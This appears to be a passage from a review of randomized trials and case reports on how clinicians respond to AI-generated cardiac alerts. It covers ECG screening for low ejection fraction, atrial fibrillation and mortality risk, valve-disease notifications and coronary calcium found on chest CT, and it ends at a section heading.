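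Later reviews support the finding on diagnoses, with some caution. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* pools EAGLE with a hospital trial in Taiwan and a trial among pregnant women and new mothers in Nigeria. Across the three, clinicians who saw the model's results made 36% more diagnoses (95% confidence interval 12% to 64%). However, Naye, Ouellet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, judged EAGLE at high risk of bias and had concerns about how such trials identified participants and measured outcomes. None of the 11 studies in their review reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI system or overrode it.

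### An email with weekly reminders

The alert was an email, sent outside the patient's record and only for positive results. A report went into the record whether the result was positive or negative. The team spent four months designing the report with clinicians, according to *Clinical trial design data for electrocardiogram artificial intelligence-guided screening* (Yao, McCoy and colleagues, 2019). A positive report suggested an echocardiogram, and a negative one required no action.

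The email suggested considering an echocardiogram and told the clinician where to find the report. Clinicians who neither ordered the scan nor gave a reason for declining received reminders, which Naye and colleagues describe as weekly. A clinician could miss one email, as Vanderbilt's neurologists could miss the icon, but several would have been harder to miss. The trial had no group that received only one email, so it can't show how much the reminders added.

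Sources also disagree about who received the alert. Thao and colleagues say it went to the clinician who ordered the ECG. Barry, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, say it always went to the patient's primary-care clinician, even when someone else had ordered the test. The second account is more convincing because clinicians they interviewed complained about this arrangement.

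### Clinicians who often followed the alerts

Rushlow, Croghan and colleagues (2022), in *Clinician Adoption of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm*, compared 165 clinicians within the alert group, in an analysis that covered all 11,573 patients. They classed the 41 clinicians who most often ordered an echocardiogram after an alert as high adopters and the other 124 as low adopters. High adopters diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 33.9% of their flagged patients and low adopters in 16.9%.

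This comparison is partly circular. Clinicians diagnose a low ejection fraction with an echocardiogram, so those who order more of them will usually make more diagnoses. If 39% of scans of flagged patients show the condition, as in the alert group overall, a clinician who scans 87% of flagged patients will diagnose 34% of them, and one who scans 43% will diagnose 17%. Those figures nearly match the published rates, so high adopters could have made more diagnoses without being any better at choosing whom to scan.

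Some clinicians may also have been high adopters by chance. The diagnosis rate across the whole alert group was 19.5%, much closer to the low adopters' rate than to the high adopters'. If both analyses counted diagnoses in the same way, high adopters saw only about 15% of the flagged patients, or two or three each over eight months, compared with nearly five for each low adopter. A clinician who orders scans for half of flagged patients on average would order them for both of two patients one time in four, but for all of five patients only one time in 32.

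Patients the model did not flag offer a better comparison. High adopters' higher rate with flagged patients would look more like a response to the alerts if they did not also scan and diagnose more unflagged patients. Otherwise, they would simply be clinicians who order more echocardiograms. Across the whole trial, clinicians scanned 17.3% of unflagged patients in the alert group and 17.0% in the usual-care group, so the alerts did not make them scan more freely. These trial-wide figures can't show whether high adopters differed from their colleagues before the trial began.

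High adopters were more often nurse practitioners and physician assistants than doctors, and more often worked in family medicine than in internal medicine. They also tended to have less complex patients. According to Mayo Clinic's press release, a clinician's age, gender, years of experience and number of patients made no significant difference.

In the same press release, Rushlow describes high adopters as less experienced with complex patients, but the finding itself is about the patients they had. A patient with cancer, kidney disease and an earlier heart scan gives a clinician more reasons to decline another test and less time in the visit to think about it. Low adopters may therefore have been right not to act on some of the warnings.

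Mayo Clinic holds a patent on the model, and three of Rushlow's co-authors may benefit financially from it. Mayo says it will not profit from using the model on its own patients.

### Why some clinicians did not act

Barry and colleagues interviewed 29 clinicians who had each received at least one positive result. The clinicians came from the five care teams that had followed the alerts most often and the five that had followed them least. Neither the interviewers nor the participants knew which group a team was in.

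Many participants saw value in the tool, and one admitted that they would have missed a diagnosis without it. Others objected that some warnings did not suit the patient. One "started almost disregarding" the alerts after receiving a couple about patients with known heart disease. Another doubted a warning about a patient with end-stage liver disease. Clinicians also did not know when to repeat an echocardiogram. Most of these objections were judgements about particular patients, and some were probably right.

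Clinicians objected that some patients needed cancer treatment first. They also worried about charging somebody several thousand dollars for a normal result, and about delaying scans for people who needed them more urgently. A few doubted that finding the condition before it caused symptoms would help patients in the long run. Barry and colleagues suggest that those clinicians may not have known the evidence for early treatment.

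Alerts that arrived outside a visit also created extra work. One clinician said that ordering the scan would be easy with the patient in the room, but outside a visit it meant an extra half-hour phone call, which the clinician had no time to make. Some were uncomfortable phoning a patient who felt well to say that a computer suspected heart failure. Another imagined the patient asking why the doctor had not already found it. A less urgent alert can therefore take more effort to act on, because the patient has usually gone home by the time it arrives.

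Clinicians found the emails awkward because the messages did not link to the patient's record. Security, regulation and technical problems had kept the alert out of the record system, but the clinicians did not know that. They rarely opened the full report after reading the email, and some could not remember where to find it. The repeated reminders irritated them and left them unsure which alerts they had already dealt with.

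Some clinicians questioned whether the result was their responsibility, especially when an emergency department had ordered the ECG. Neither ignoring the warning nor passing it to a colleague who probably already knew seemed right to them. One clinician's patient was in hospital with cardiologists already involved, so the clinician just told them about the warning. Another clinician complained that the work came back to the primary-care doctor no matter where the test had been ordered.

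These clinicians were unsure who should act on an ECG that somebody else had ordered, perhaps as part of treatment already under way. This is a narrower complaint than the view that heart disease belongs to cardiologists, since they could order an echocardiogram themselves, and many did. EAGLE could have tested whether this uncertainty mattered by comparing echocardiogram rates for ECGs that the recipient had ordered with rates for ECGs from elsewhere. The larger effect among outpatients would fit such a difference, but it also fits the simpler explanation that hospital patients get echocardiograms anyway.

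Barry and colleagues found no prominent differences between what the high-adherence and low-adherence teams said. Doubts about responsibility or cost may therefore have been common among both clinicians who ordered the scan and those who did not. But with so few participants, the interviews could easily have missed a moderate difference, and they do not show how often each reason stopped a clinician from acting.

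### The EchoNext case

In February 2025, 45-year-old Louie Quiros went to a New York emergency department after four days of coughing up blood and struggling to breathe (The Star, *Doctors thought it was asthma. AI flagged a serious heart problem*, 2026). His heart was beating fast, but a chest X-ray showed nothing abnormal. His ECG was abnormal and suggested possible coronary heart disease, which is rare at his age, but it did not point to a clear diagnosis. The doctors learned that he had been exposed to wildfire smoke in California and sent him home with asthma medicine and an inhaler.

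Advisory Board (2026) reports that, as part of a clinical trial, researchers later analysed ECGs from across NewYork-Presbyterian, the hospital system that had treated Quiros. They used EchoNext, a model that screens for several structural heart problems, including valve disease and weak heart muscle. According to TechTarget, it flagged Quiros as high risk, and an outpatient echocardiogram then showed that his heart was weak. He was diagnosed with heart failure and eventually received a transplant. *Nature Medicine* published the case on June 22, 2026.

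Pathway Labs, which sells EchoNext, called this the world's first heart transplant due to AI detection of disease when it announced the product's launch and $8.5 million in funding. The company's founder, Pierre Elias, is also NewYork-Presbyterian's medical director for artificial intelligence and one of the doctors who published the case.

A test on 3,200 ECGs gives better evidence than this case that the model can read ECGs well. NewYork-Presbyterian reports that EchoNext correctly identified 77% of structural heart problems in the test, while 13 cardiologists had an accuracy of 64%. The test compared readings of ECG data, but an emergency doctor also has the patient's symptoms, history and blood tests.

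In *AI will beat your doctor*, Vinay Prasad, a cancer doctor who often criticises medical research, argues that those other facts should have been enough. He notes that Quiros was a 45-year-old smoker with shortness of breath, a clearly abnormal ECG and a raised blood marker. He thinks most doctors would agree that such a patient needs a full cardiac work-up, including an echocardiogram, and he calls the care borderline malpractice. He also faults the case report for not naming the marker or giving its level. He suspects that the notes left out physical signs of heart failure, but offers no direct evidence for this.

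Accounts of the blood test conflict. TechTarget says that the laboratory results appeared normal, whereas Prasad, in a detailed critique of the published report, says that a marker of heart damage was raised. A raised marker would make asthma a much less satisfactory explanation for the breathlessness. Prasad also knew the outcome when he judged the decision, while the emergency doctors had a recent smoke exposure that seemed to explain the symptom.

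Prasad says that AI can catch doctors' errors and that patients need it to, but he disputes the claim that the software found something doctors could not have found. If he is right, the software acted as a second check in Quiros's case and caught a lapse in ordinary care, which is still useful to the patient. It also means that the emergency department already had a warning in the abnormal ECG and did not follow it up with a heart scan. An AI alert on the same day might have changed the doctors' minds, or they might have explained it away too.

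How a hospital uses the software affects whether it can provide that second check. In Quiros's case, the researchers ran EchoNext on ECGs without waiting for a doctor to suspect heart disease. NewYork-Presbyterian says that clinicians can now also get a prediction by submitting an ECG through OpenEvidence, an online platform for doctors. But a doctor who is satisfied that the patient has asthma has little reason to submit the ECG.

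The case shows that a model can flag an ECG after the patient has gone home and that the flag can lead to treatment, but not how often this happens. To work that out, researchers would need to know how many patients EchoNext flagged, how many of them had a scan and how many were ill. *Nature Medicine* is unlikely to publish case reports about warnings that did not lead to treatment. Follow-up may also have been more reliable in a clinical trial than it would be in an ordinary clinic.

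The case also doesn't show what would have happened without the alert. Quiros was seriously ill, so he might have returned to hospital and been diagnosed there, or he might have died first. In EAGLE, which had a comparison group, clinicians diagnosed 19.5% of flagged patients when they received alerts and 14.5% when they didn't, so they would probably have made about three in four of the diagnoses within 90 days anyway.

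## Heart alerts sent to hospital doctors outside cardiology

Four randomized trials of heart alerts offer some evidence on whether a doctor's specialty changes the response to an alert. The Vanderbilt trial and EAGLE could not show this because neither compared specialists with non-specialists. In three of the four trials, all from Taiwan, a model read hospital patients' ECGs and warned the doctors in charge. The fourth, in the United States, sent messages about diseased heart valves to cardiologists and other clinicians, and compared their effect across specialties.

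### Anticoagulants for an irregular heartbeat

In atrial fibrillation, the heart's upper chambers quiver instead of beating regularly. Blood can pool there and form a clot, which causes a stroke if it travels to the brain. Anticoagulants, drugs that slow clotting, lower this risk but make bleeding more likely. The risk of stroke builds over months and years, so a doctor treating a patient's pneumonia can put off the decision about anticoagulants without obvious harm that week.

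*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled ECGs for Atrial Fibrillation Identification and Enhanced Oral Anticoagulant Adoption* (2025) reports a trial of atrial fibrillation alerts at two Taiwanese hospitals. Researchers randomly assigned 120 non-cardiologists to receive alerts and 113 to receive none. The software sent an alert when it found atrial fibrillation on the ECG of an emergency or hospital patient who had no earlier diagnosis of it and took no anticoagulant. The patient also needed a score of at least 1 (for men) or 2 (for women) on a standard scale of stroke risk. Women start with one point, so the rule required at least one risk factor besides sex, such as high blood pressure or diabetes.

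The model found 275 such patients in the alert group and 245 in the comparison group. Within 90 days of leaving hospital, 23.3% of those in the alert group and 12.0% of those in the comparison group had a prescription for one of the newer anticoagulants (hazard ratio 1.85, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.07). That is about one extra prescription for every nine patients the model flagged. Doctors in the alert group also diagnosed atrial fibrillation more often (hazard ratio 1.40, 1.03 to 1.90).

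Echocardiograms and visits to cardiologists did not differ significantly between the groups. Many of the doctors probably wrote the extra prescriptions themselves, since visits to cardiologists should have risen if they had mainly referred patients to cardiology. Non-cardiologists may be fairly willing to treat a heart condition when the treatment is a tablet they already prescribe. But with roughly 260 flagged patients in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest rise in referrals.

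Strokes and deaths did not differ significantly either, but the trial was almost certainly too small to detect a difference. The alerts led to about 31 more patients on anticoagulants. If each had a 5% yearly risk of stroke and the drug prevented two-thirds of strokes, treating all 31 would prevent about one stroke a year.

The researchers conclude that the alert reduced the disparity in care between cardiologists and non-cardiologists. Non-cardiologists who received alerts prescribed anticoagulants almost twice as often as those who did not, which would narrow any gap if cardiologists prescribed them more. But the trial randomized no cardiologists, so measuring the gap requires a comparison outside the experiment. Cardiologists' patients differ from other doctors' patients, partly because many of them are in hospital for heart problems.

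Even with the alert, 76.7% of flagged patients had no such prescription after 90 days. Some were probably at high risk of bleeding, and the model will have misclassified some tracings. The drug also has a smaller benefit for patients with only one risk factor, so a doctor could reasonably leave some of them untreated.

### A weak heart and the call to cardiology

An alert about a weak heart had a less straightforward effect at Tri-Service General Hospital in Taipei. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial among 13,631 inpatients who were under the care of non-cardiologists and had ECGs between November 2022 and May 2023. The model, much like Mayo's in EAGLE, screened for an ejection fraction of 50% or less. When it rated a patient in the alert group as high risk, a warning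 appeared on the doctor's screen, and the doctor decided whether to act on it.

The alert group had more new diagnoses of a low ejection fraction within 30 days than the control group (1.5% against 1.1%; hazard ratio 1.50, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 2.03). But doctors did not order more echocardiograms. To find out why, Tsai and colleagues divided the high-risk patients by whether a cardiologist had been consulted, in an analysis they had not planned before the trial.

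| High-risk patients | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| All | 629 | 583 |
| **With a cardiology consultation** | 184 (29.3%) | 137 (23.5%) |
| Had an echocardiogram | 96 (52.2%) | 68 (49.6%) |
| Scan showed a low ejection fraction | 36 | 17 |
| **Without a cardiology consultation** | 445 (70.7%) | 446 (76.5%) |
| Had an echocardiogram | 135 (30.3%) | 180 (40.4%) |
| Scan showed a low ejection fraction | 43 | 33 |

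Doctors who received the alert consulted cardiologists about more of their high-risk patients. But among patients for whom no one consulted a cardiologist, fewer had a scan than in the comparison group. Overall, 36.7% of high-risk patients in the alert group had a scan, compared with 42.5% without the alert. Tsai and colleagues found no significant difference in their own analysis, which accounted for timing and individual doctors. A simple comparison of the two percentages gives a p-value of about 0.04, so the evidence for a decrease is borderline.

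One explanation is that the alert led doctors to leave the decision about the scan to a cardiologist. A surgeon who notices something odd on a patient's ECG before an operation might, without an alert, order an echocardiogram as a precaution. If an alert warns of possible heart failure, the surgeon might see the problem as one for a specialist and call a cardiologist to decide about the scan. This works well when the surgeon calls, but if the surgeon leaves the decision to cardiology and never calls, the patient is less likely to get a scan than if no alert had appeared.

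The figures also fit a simpler explanation. Doctors probably called cardiologists about the patients who worried them most, many of whom would have had a scan anyway. Counting those patients in the consultation group leaves patients with less need of a scan in the other group, so that group's scan rate falls even if no doctor becomes more reluctant to order one.

By a rough calculation, this sorting could explain at most about half of the ten-point fall, assuming the alert only added consultations and prevented none. If the alert group had behaved like the comparison group, about 481 of its 629 high-risk patients would have had no consultation, and 194 of those would have had a scan. Only 445 had no consultation, so the alert led to consultations for about 36 more patients. If all 36 would have had a scan without the alert, 158 scans would remain among the 445 patients, a rate of 35.5%, compared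 with the actual 30.3%. The remaining five points or so could reflect doctors leaving the scan to cardiology, but a gap of that size could also be chance.

Tsai and colleagues suggest that doctors trusted the AI result and ordered scans more selectively, while doctors without it ordered scans as a precaution. That would make more sense for patients the model rated as low risk, since a reassuring result is a good reason to skip a scan. But the scan rate for low-risk patients without a consultation was almost the same with the AI report (13.1%) as without it (13.2%). It is harder to see why trusting a high-risk result would lead a doctor to order fewer scans.

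Even among patients whom no cardiologist saw, fewer scans did not lead to fewer diagnoses. In that group, 32% of scans showed a low ejection fraction with the alert, compared with 18% without it. Tsai and colleagues propose that the alert may have prompted doctors to examine patients more closely and scan those more likely to have a low ejection fraction. After adjusting for the slightly different sizes of the two groups, the alert led to about 25 extra diagnoses among high-risk patients, about 18 of them in patients whose doctors had consulted a cardiologist.

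In the alert group, 88 of the 184 patients who had a cardiology consultation did not get an echocardiogram. The cardiologist may have had good reasons, such as a recent normal scan. Another 310 high-risk patients in the group (49.3%) had neither a consultation nor a scan, compared with 45.6% without the alert. The alert seems to have changed which patients got a consultation or scan without increasing the share who got either.

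Unlike these alerts, EAGLE's led to more scans. Tsai and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that several specialists already watch hospital patients closely. Ward doctors may also find it easier to hand a problem over, because they can ask a cardiologist in the same building, while a family doctor often has to order the scan first. EAGLE's repeated reminders could also explain part of the difference.

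There are other reasons for caution about the Taipei result. The researchers randomized patients by their record numbers, so one doctor could have patients in both groups and might have treated those without alerts differently after seeing alerts about the others. They had also registered a different trial, with 84,000 patients at several centres and an ejection fraction of 35% or less within 90 days as the main outcome, and did not update the registration until October 2024, well after the last patients had joined. The change to a higher cut-off matters because the alert did not help doctors find the weakest hearts. They diagnosed an ejection fraction of 30% or less in 15 high-risk patients with the alert and 17 without it.

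### A warning that the patient may die

The third Taiwanese trial used a more urgent message. Its model estimated from ECGs which hospital patients were at high risk of dying, and the software sent the doctor a report and a warning about each one. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) gives results for 15,965 patients under 39 physicians. According to a later review, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, all the patients came in through emergency or internal medicine departments, and each warning went to the physician responsible for that patient.

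Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group and 4.3% in the comparison group had died (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). This is about one fewer death per 143 patients, although the upper end of the interval is close to 1, which would mean no effect. The reduction occurred mainly among patients with high-risk ECGs, for whom the hazard ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90).

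High-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care than those in the comparison group, so doctors seem to have acted on the warnings. The researchers say it is not yet clear exactly how the alert reduced deaths. Deaths from heart disease among high-risk patients fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, a surprisingly large drop for an alert that provided no treatment itself. The confidence interval runs from a 44% to a 99% reduction, which suggests that the result is based on very few deaths.

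This alert differed from the low-ejection-fraction alert in responsibility as well as urgency. Whoever is in charge of a patient is responsible for addressing a risk of death, whatever its cause, and hospital doctors routinely move deteriorating patients to closer monitoring. A surgeon could see a weak heart as cardiology's problem, but could hardly see a patient who might die on the ward that way. Because the more urgent alert was also more clearly within the doctor's remit, comparing the two trials can't show whether urgency or responsibility made the difference.

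The death rates also don't show how often doctors responded, because a few well-timed transfers to intensive care could save many lives even if doctors dismissed most of the warnings. The low-ejection-fraction trial, by contrast, found almost identical death rates after 30 days (4.3% with the alert and 4.5% without), which is unsurprising because the benefits of treating that condition build up over years.

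### Messages about diseased heart valves

The ALERT trial, which ran in 35 American hospitals from August 2024 to September 2025, concerned two heart valve diseases. Aortic stenosis narrows the valve through which blood leaves the heart, and mitral regurgitation is a leak in a valve inside the heart. The trial's design paper, *A Randomized Trial Evaluating Automated Notifications for the Identification and Treatment* (Batchelor, Lindman and colleagues, 2025), reports that people with untreated severe aortic stenosis live for about two years on average after symptoms begin, and that nearly half of those with symptoms do not get a new valve. Even so, a message about the disease can usually wait a few days.

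Tempus AI, a Chicago company, supplied the software and sponsored the trial, which it funded jointly with Medtronic. Medtronic makes replacement heart valves and stands to sell more of them if clinicians refer more patients. It took part in the steering committee, reviewed the protocol and helped check the analysis. This doesn't invalidate the randomized comparison, but both companies had a stake in the trial's question and its result.

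Press coverage described the messages as AI alerts, though the software's task was simpler than reading an ECG. It used language processing to find measurements and descriptions in the written report of an echocardiogram and applied fixed rules to them. For aortic stenosis, one rule required a valve opening of no more than one square centimetre and at least one sign of raised pressure or fast flow across the valve. For mitral regurgitation, the report had to describe the leak as severe or moderate to severe. The message therefore repeated a finding already in the report, so the trial mainly tested whether a reminder improves follow-up.

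The software sent the message to the clinician's inbox in the patient record system one to five days after an outpatient's scan, or after an inpatient went home. The message listed the findings and the guideline recommendations. Some hospitals added a button for referring the patient to the valve team, a group of cardiologists and surgeons who jointly decide on treatment. The trial excluded scans ordered by members of this team or by cardiac surgeons, and patients who already had an appointment with the team or a scheduled procedure.

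The results for procedures and team evaluations within 90 days come from *Automated Alerts to Improve Timely Evaluation and Treatment of Valvular Heart Disease* (Batchelor, Lindman and colleagues, 2026). The group sizes and data on deaths come from the American College of Cardiology's *ALERT* (2026).

| | Messages | No messages |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 376 | 389 |
| Echocardiograms | 1,137 | 879 |
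| Valve procedure | 13.4% | 9.6% |
| Evaluation by the valve team | 22.7% | 17.9% |
| Deaths | 43 | 18 |

The messages led to about one extra procedure for every 26 scans and one extra evaluation for every 21. For the main result, the researchers compared each patient in the message group with each patient in the other group. The patient who had a valve procedure first won the comparison, or, if neither had one, the patient who saw the valve team first. Patients in the message group won 1.27 times as many comparisons as they lost (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.54).

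*New study shows AI alerts help more heart patients*, an announcement from Batchelor's own hospital system, Inova, lists a "27% improvement in clinician awareness" among the findings. The study's main outcome counted procedures and visits, which are more useful to a patient than awareness but do not measure it. A clinician who read the message and decided against a referral was just as aware as one who referred the patient.

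More patients died in the message group, and its larger size does not explain the difference, as deaths equaled 3.8% of the scans in that group and 2.0% in the other. If each scan came from a different, unrelated patient, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 40. The true probability is somewhat higher because some patients had more than one scan and patients of the same clinician tend to be similar. The trial was not designed to measure survival, and the message group may have included sicker patients, since its clinicians also ordered more of the qualifying scans. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that extra procedures within 90 days help patients live longer.

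In an earlier trial of 940 patients at Mass General Brigham, messages to clinicians also increased valve replacement among patients with severe aortic stenosis, particularly those with symptoms (Krigel, 2025, *Electronic Alerts Improve Treatment Rates of Valvular Heart Disease*). Clinicians who received a message were also more likely to recognize the disease and refer the patient to a specialist, according to Mass General Brigham's *Clinical Trial Shows Electronic Provider Notifications Can Improve Rates of Treatment*.

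### Cardiologists and everyone else

ALERT is the only one of the four trials with a reported test of whether the effect depended on the clinician's specialty. Batchelor and colleagues found no evidence that it did. Chance alone would produce differences between specialties at least as large as those in the data more than 10% of the time. They describe the comparison as planned in advance, but their design paper lists only subgroups based on patients' characteristics and hospital sites.

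A result like this is weak evidence that specialties respond equally, because a trial large enough to detect an overall effect is usually too small to detect a difference between two groups within it. Each group contains only some of the patients, and comparing the groups combines the uncertainty in both estimates.

A trial of ALERT's size could easily miss a large difference between cardiologists and other clinicians. Suppose that cardiologists had ordered half of the scans in each group, and that the messages raised valve-team evaluations by 7.2 percentage points for cardiologists and 2.4 points for everyone else, which averages out at the 4.8 points the trial found. Although the effect on cardiologists would be three times as large, a trial of this size would give a p-value above 0.10 for the difference about six times in ten. The test would be weaker still after allowing for the grouping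 of patients by clinician, or if the split between specialties were uneven. Uneven splits may be common. In *Sex Differences in the Clinical Recognition of Significant Aortic Stenosis*, cardiologists had ordered only 25% of the scans.

The test also compares how much the messages changed care in each specialty, not how much care patients received. If evaluations rose from 25% to 30% among cardiologists' patients and from 10% to 15% among other clinicians' patients, the effect would be five points in both groups, but the second group would still be half as likely to see the valve team. Determining whether specialty affects under-response therefore requires the rates for both groups.

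The way the software chose recipients further limits the comparison. An outpatient's message went to whoever had ordered the scan. For an inpatient, the software looked first for a cardiologist who had ordered the scan, then for a cardiologist managing the patient's care, then for the primary-care clinician, and finally for any other clinician who had ordered it. Many messages that might have gone to a surgeon or a general physician therefore went to a cardiologist. This order makes sense for getting patients treated, but it removes some of the cases that would best show how clinicians handle a finding outside their field.

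Clinicians within one specialty also differ widely. Cardiovascular Business' *AI-powered EHR alerts make a world of difference for cardiologists, heart patients* quotes Batchelor and colleagues on how much a patient's chance of a valve procedure depends on the treating physician, with "marked heterogeneity even among cardiologists". Some cardiologists may be closer to a typical family doctor than to their most active colleagues in how promptly they refer patients.

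A better test would send the same message, about similar patients, to randomly chosen cardiologists and non-cardiologists, with enough of both to detect a moderate difference. Each specialty would need a comparison group without messages, to separate the response to the message from the specialty's usual practice. The test should also record referrals as well as scans and procedures, because a non-cardiologist who promptly sends the patient to a colleague has responded adequately. In the Taipei trial, some of the doctors who ordered no scan had called a cardiologist, so counting only scans could be misleading.

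### The 77% who did not see the valve team

After a message, 77.3% of patients had no recorded evaluation by the valve team within 90 days. The trial counted visits, so this figure is not the share of messages that clinicians ignored. A clinician who made a referral the same day would appear not to have responded if the first free appointment was four months away or the patient did not turn up. The records may also omit visits to hospitals outside the five participating health systems.

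Other patients may not have needed the team yet. Severe aortic stenosis without symptoms does not always call for an immediate procedure, and a general cardiologist can monitor it. Batchelor and colleagues note that patients with mitral regurgitation often need further tests before anyone can decide on treatment. Some will have been too frail for a procedure, or will have declined one after talking to their own doctor. The software also makes some mistakes. In an earlier study at two hospital systems, 92.9% of the patients it identified as having moderate or severe aortic stenosis had it.

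Some messages also went to the wrong person, because the primary-care field in a hospital record can name a clinician who no longer looks after the patient. A doctor who receives a message about a former patient might reasonably assume that somebody else is dealing with it. If the patient then goes without follow-up, the routing is more at fault than the doctor's judgement. Batchelor and colleagues suggest that future systems should first try to reach the clinician who ordered the scan.

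The trial does provide a minimum for missed care among patients whose clinicians received no message. The evaluation rate was 4.8 percentage points higher with messages than without. If those extra evaluations were worthwhile, at least one in 21 patients in the comparison group missed an evaluation that a simple reminder would have brought about, because their clinicians had the same finding in the written report but did not follow it up in time. The true share may be much larger, because some clinicians who got a message will have wrongly left it unanswered. Only a review of those patients' records, like the one Park and colleagues carried out in Seoul, could show how many.

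## Coronary calcium found on chest scans done for other reasons

The valve messages in ALERT concerned scans ordered to examine the heart. Coronary calcium, which collects in the heart's arteries, is often an incidental finding, meaning it turns up on a test ordered for another reason. If a lung specialist orders a chest scan because of a cough, coronary calcium is outside the specialist's responsibility, and the harm it is a sign of is probably years away. But the patient's family doctor deals with heart risk routinely.

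### What the calcium is and how software measures it

Fatty deposits called plaque build up slowly in artery walls, and calcium collects in them late in the process. In *Coronary artery calcium score*, Patel and Williams (2026) describe calcium as a surrogate marker. Calcium rises with total plaque but does not directly show the softer kinds, which can be more dangerous.

Computed tomography (CT) builds cross-sectional pictures from X-rays, and calcium looks bright on them. The amount of calcium is usually measured with the Agatston score. For each patch in the arteries above a set density, the software multiplies the area by a weight from 1 to 4, based on the patch's peak density, then adds up the results. A patch of 6 square millimetres with a weight of 2 and another of 5 square millimetres with a weight of 4 would give a score of 12 + 20 = 32.

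Ordinary chest scans are not timed to the heartbeat, as scans made to measure coronary calcium are, so movement can blur the arteries. The contrast dye used in some scans can also hide calcium. Radiologists who comment on calcium in ordinary scans therefore usually grade it by eye as mild, moderate or severe.

Deep-learning models can produce a calcium score from the same images. Some first locate the coronary arteries, to avoid counting calcium on a heart valve, and then measure the calcium in them. According to *Digital health innovation and artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Grant, Javaid and colleagues, 2024), the most widely used model uses a single neural network for the whole process. In tests at Stanford and four other sites in the United States and Latin America, it found 82% to 94% of patients with any coronary calcium, depending on the site. Of the patients it flagged,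 87% to 100% had it.

That makes these alerts correct much more often than EAGLE's heart-failure warnings. But a correct alert only means that the patient has coronary calcium, not that they will have a heart attack or benefit from treatment.

Patel and Williams cite a meta-analysis of 94 studies that found coronary calcium in 52% of patients who had chest scans. Over about four years, patients with calcium were 2.1 times as likely to die as those without it and 2.6 times as likely to have a major event such as a heart attack. Age may explain part of these differences, since older people have more calcium and more heart attacks.

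The risk of a heart attack, stroke or similar event is higher when there is more calcium. *Coronary Artery Calcification on Non-Cardiac Gated CT Thorax Scans* (Doyle, Jain and colleagues, 2025) cites research on people with no known arterial disease. Those with a calcium score of 100 or more had a 24% risk of such an event within ten years, but only 26% of them took a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol and reduces this risk.

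If a statin would prevent a quarter of these events, treating 100 such people for ten years would prevent about six. If the risk is spread evenly over the decade, a month's delay adds roughly a one in 2,000 chance of an event for each patient. A doctor who is busy with a patient's pneumonia can therefore leave the statin until next month, as long as somebody comes back to it.

### From the radiologist to the patient

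Grant and colleagues describe a hypothetical patient, a 58-year-old smoker with high blood pressure who goes to an emergency department short of breath. A chest scan shows pneumonia, and he goes home with antibiotics. A model then scores his coronary calcium at 196. Several people could act on the score, but only some of them can prescribe a statin.

| | What they can do | How the finding can get lost |
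|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Report the calcium and suggest a review of heart risk, but not normally prescribe | The report leaves it out or mentions it only in passing |
| Doctor who ordered the scan | Prescribe a statin or pass the finding on | The doctor reads the report for pneumonia and has no plan to see the patient again |
| Family doctor | Check risk factors, prescribe a statin and follow up | The report never arrives, or the doctor does not notice the calcium in it |
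| Patient | Ask for an appointment and accept or refuse treatment | Nobody mentions the finding, or the patient does not pursue it |

An emergency doctor could prescribe a statin, but it is a long-term drug that somebody has to monitor. Passing the finding to the family doctor is therefore an adequate response, provided the family doctor receives it. Grant and colleagues say that there is no consensus on how best to tell the doctors involved, and that it is an open question who should be responsible for the next step.

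A review of more than 80 publications found that radiologists reported coronary calcium in only about 31% to 44% of the cases where it was present, according to Radiology Business. Grant and colleagues give three main reasons: radiologists do not know that guidelines recommend reporting it, doubt that it affects treatment, or lack confidence in grading it.

Where the finding appears in the report may also matter. Fisher, Vandehei and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting the Presence of Coronary Artery Calcium in the Final Impression*, reviewed chest scans from 2011 and 2012 at an American military hospital. Heart specialists checked each scan for calcium, and the researchers compared their findings with the original report. Calcium was present in 63% of the scans. (The abstract gives the total number of scans as 5,043, but the results are based on 4,953.) When calcium was present, the main text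 of the report mentioned it 81.6% of the time, but the conclusion mentioned it only 15.1% of the time.

| Where the report mentioned calcium | Patients not already on a statin who started one |
|---|---|
| In the conclusion | 12.3% |
| Only in the main text | 4.9% |
| Nowhere | 2.6% |

The difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance (p = 0.142), so mentioning calcium only in the main text may have had no effect. The difference between the first two rows is larger and statistically clearer, which would make sense if busy doctors mostly read the conclusion. But the wording was not randomized. Radiologists may have mentioned calcium in the conclusion when there was a lot of it or when they knew the patient had heart disease, and those patients had other reasons to start a statin. More than a third of the patients with calcium were already known to have coronary disease.

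Even when the scan report's conclusion mentioned coronary calcium, nearly 88% of untreated patients did not start a statin. Some will have had a good reason, such as an earlier bad reaction to the drug, but Fisher and colleagues could not check for this.

Doyle and colleagues reviewed 186 medical inpatients aged 40 to 75 who had a chest scan at a Dublin hospital in February and March 2025. Radiologists had reported calcium in 53 of them, and the finding was new for 36. All 36 had their blood pressure and smoking status recorded, which hospitals do routinely. Only 14 (39%) had a test of LDL cholesterol, the kind that statins lower, and 16 (44%) had the standard blood test for diabetes.

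Twelve of the 14 cholesterol results were above the target, and doctors treated six of those 12 patients. They treated only six of the 23 patients with high blood pressure. Doyle and colleagues suggest that acute illness takes priority in hospital and that doctors may dismiss a report without a score.

These are small numbers from one hospital, and they cover only care during the admission. The low figure is a failure of care only if nobody did the tests afterwards. A family doctor could have done them a month later, which might even have been a better time, because acute illness can distort a cholesterol reading.

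Doyle and colleagues also find it concerning that none of the 36 patients had a stress test, which checks the heart during exertion. But according to Patel and Williams, British guidance treats any calcium as a reason to review risk factors, not as a reason for more imaging in a patient without symptoms. A hospital that counted stress tests would therefore judge the same doctors more harshly than one that counted cholesterol tests.

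### Sending the finding to somebody who can treat it

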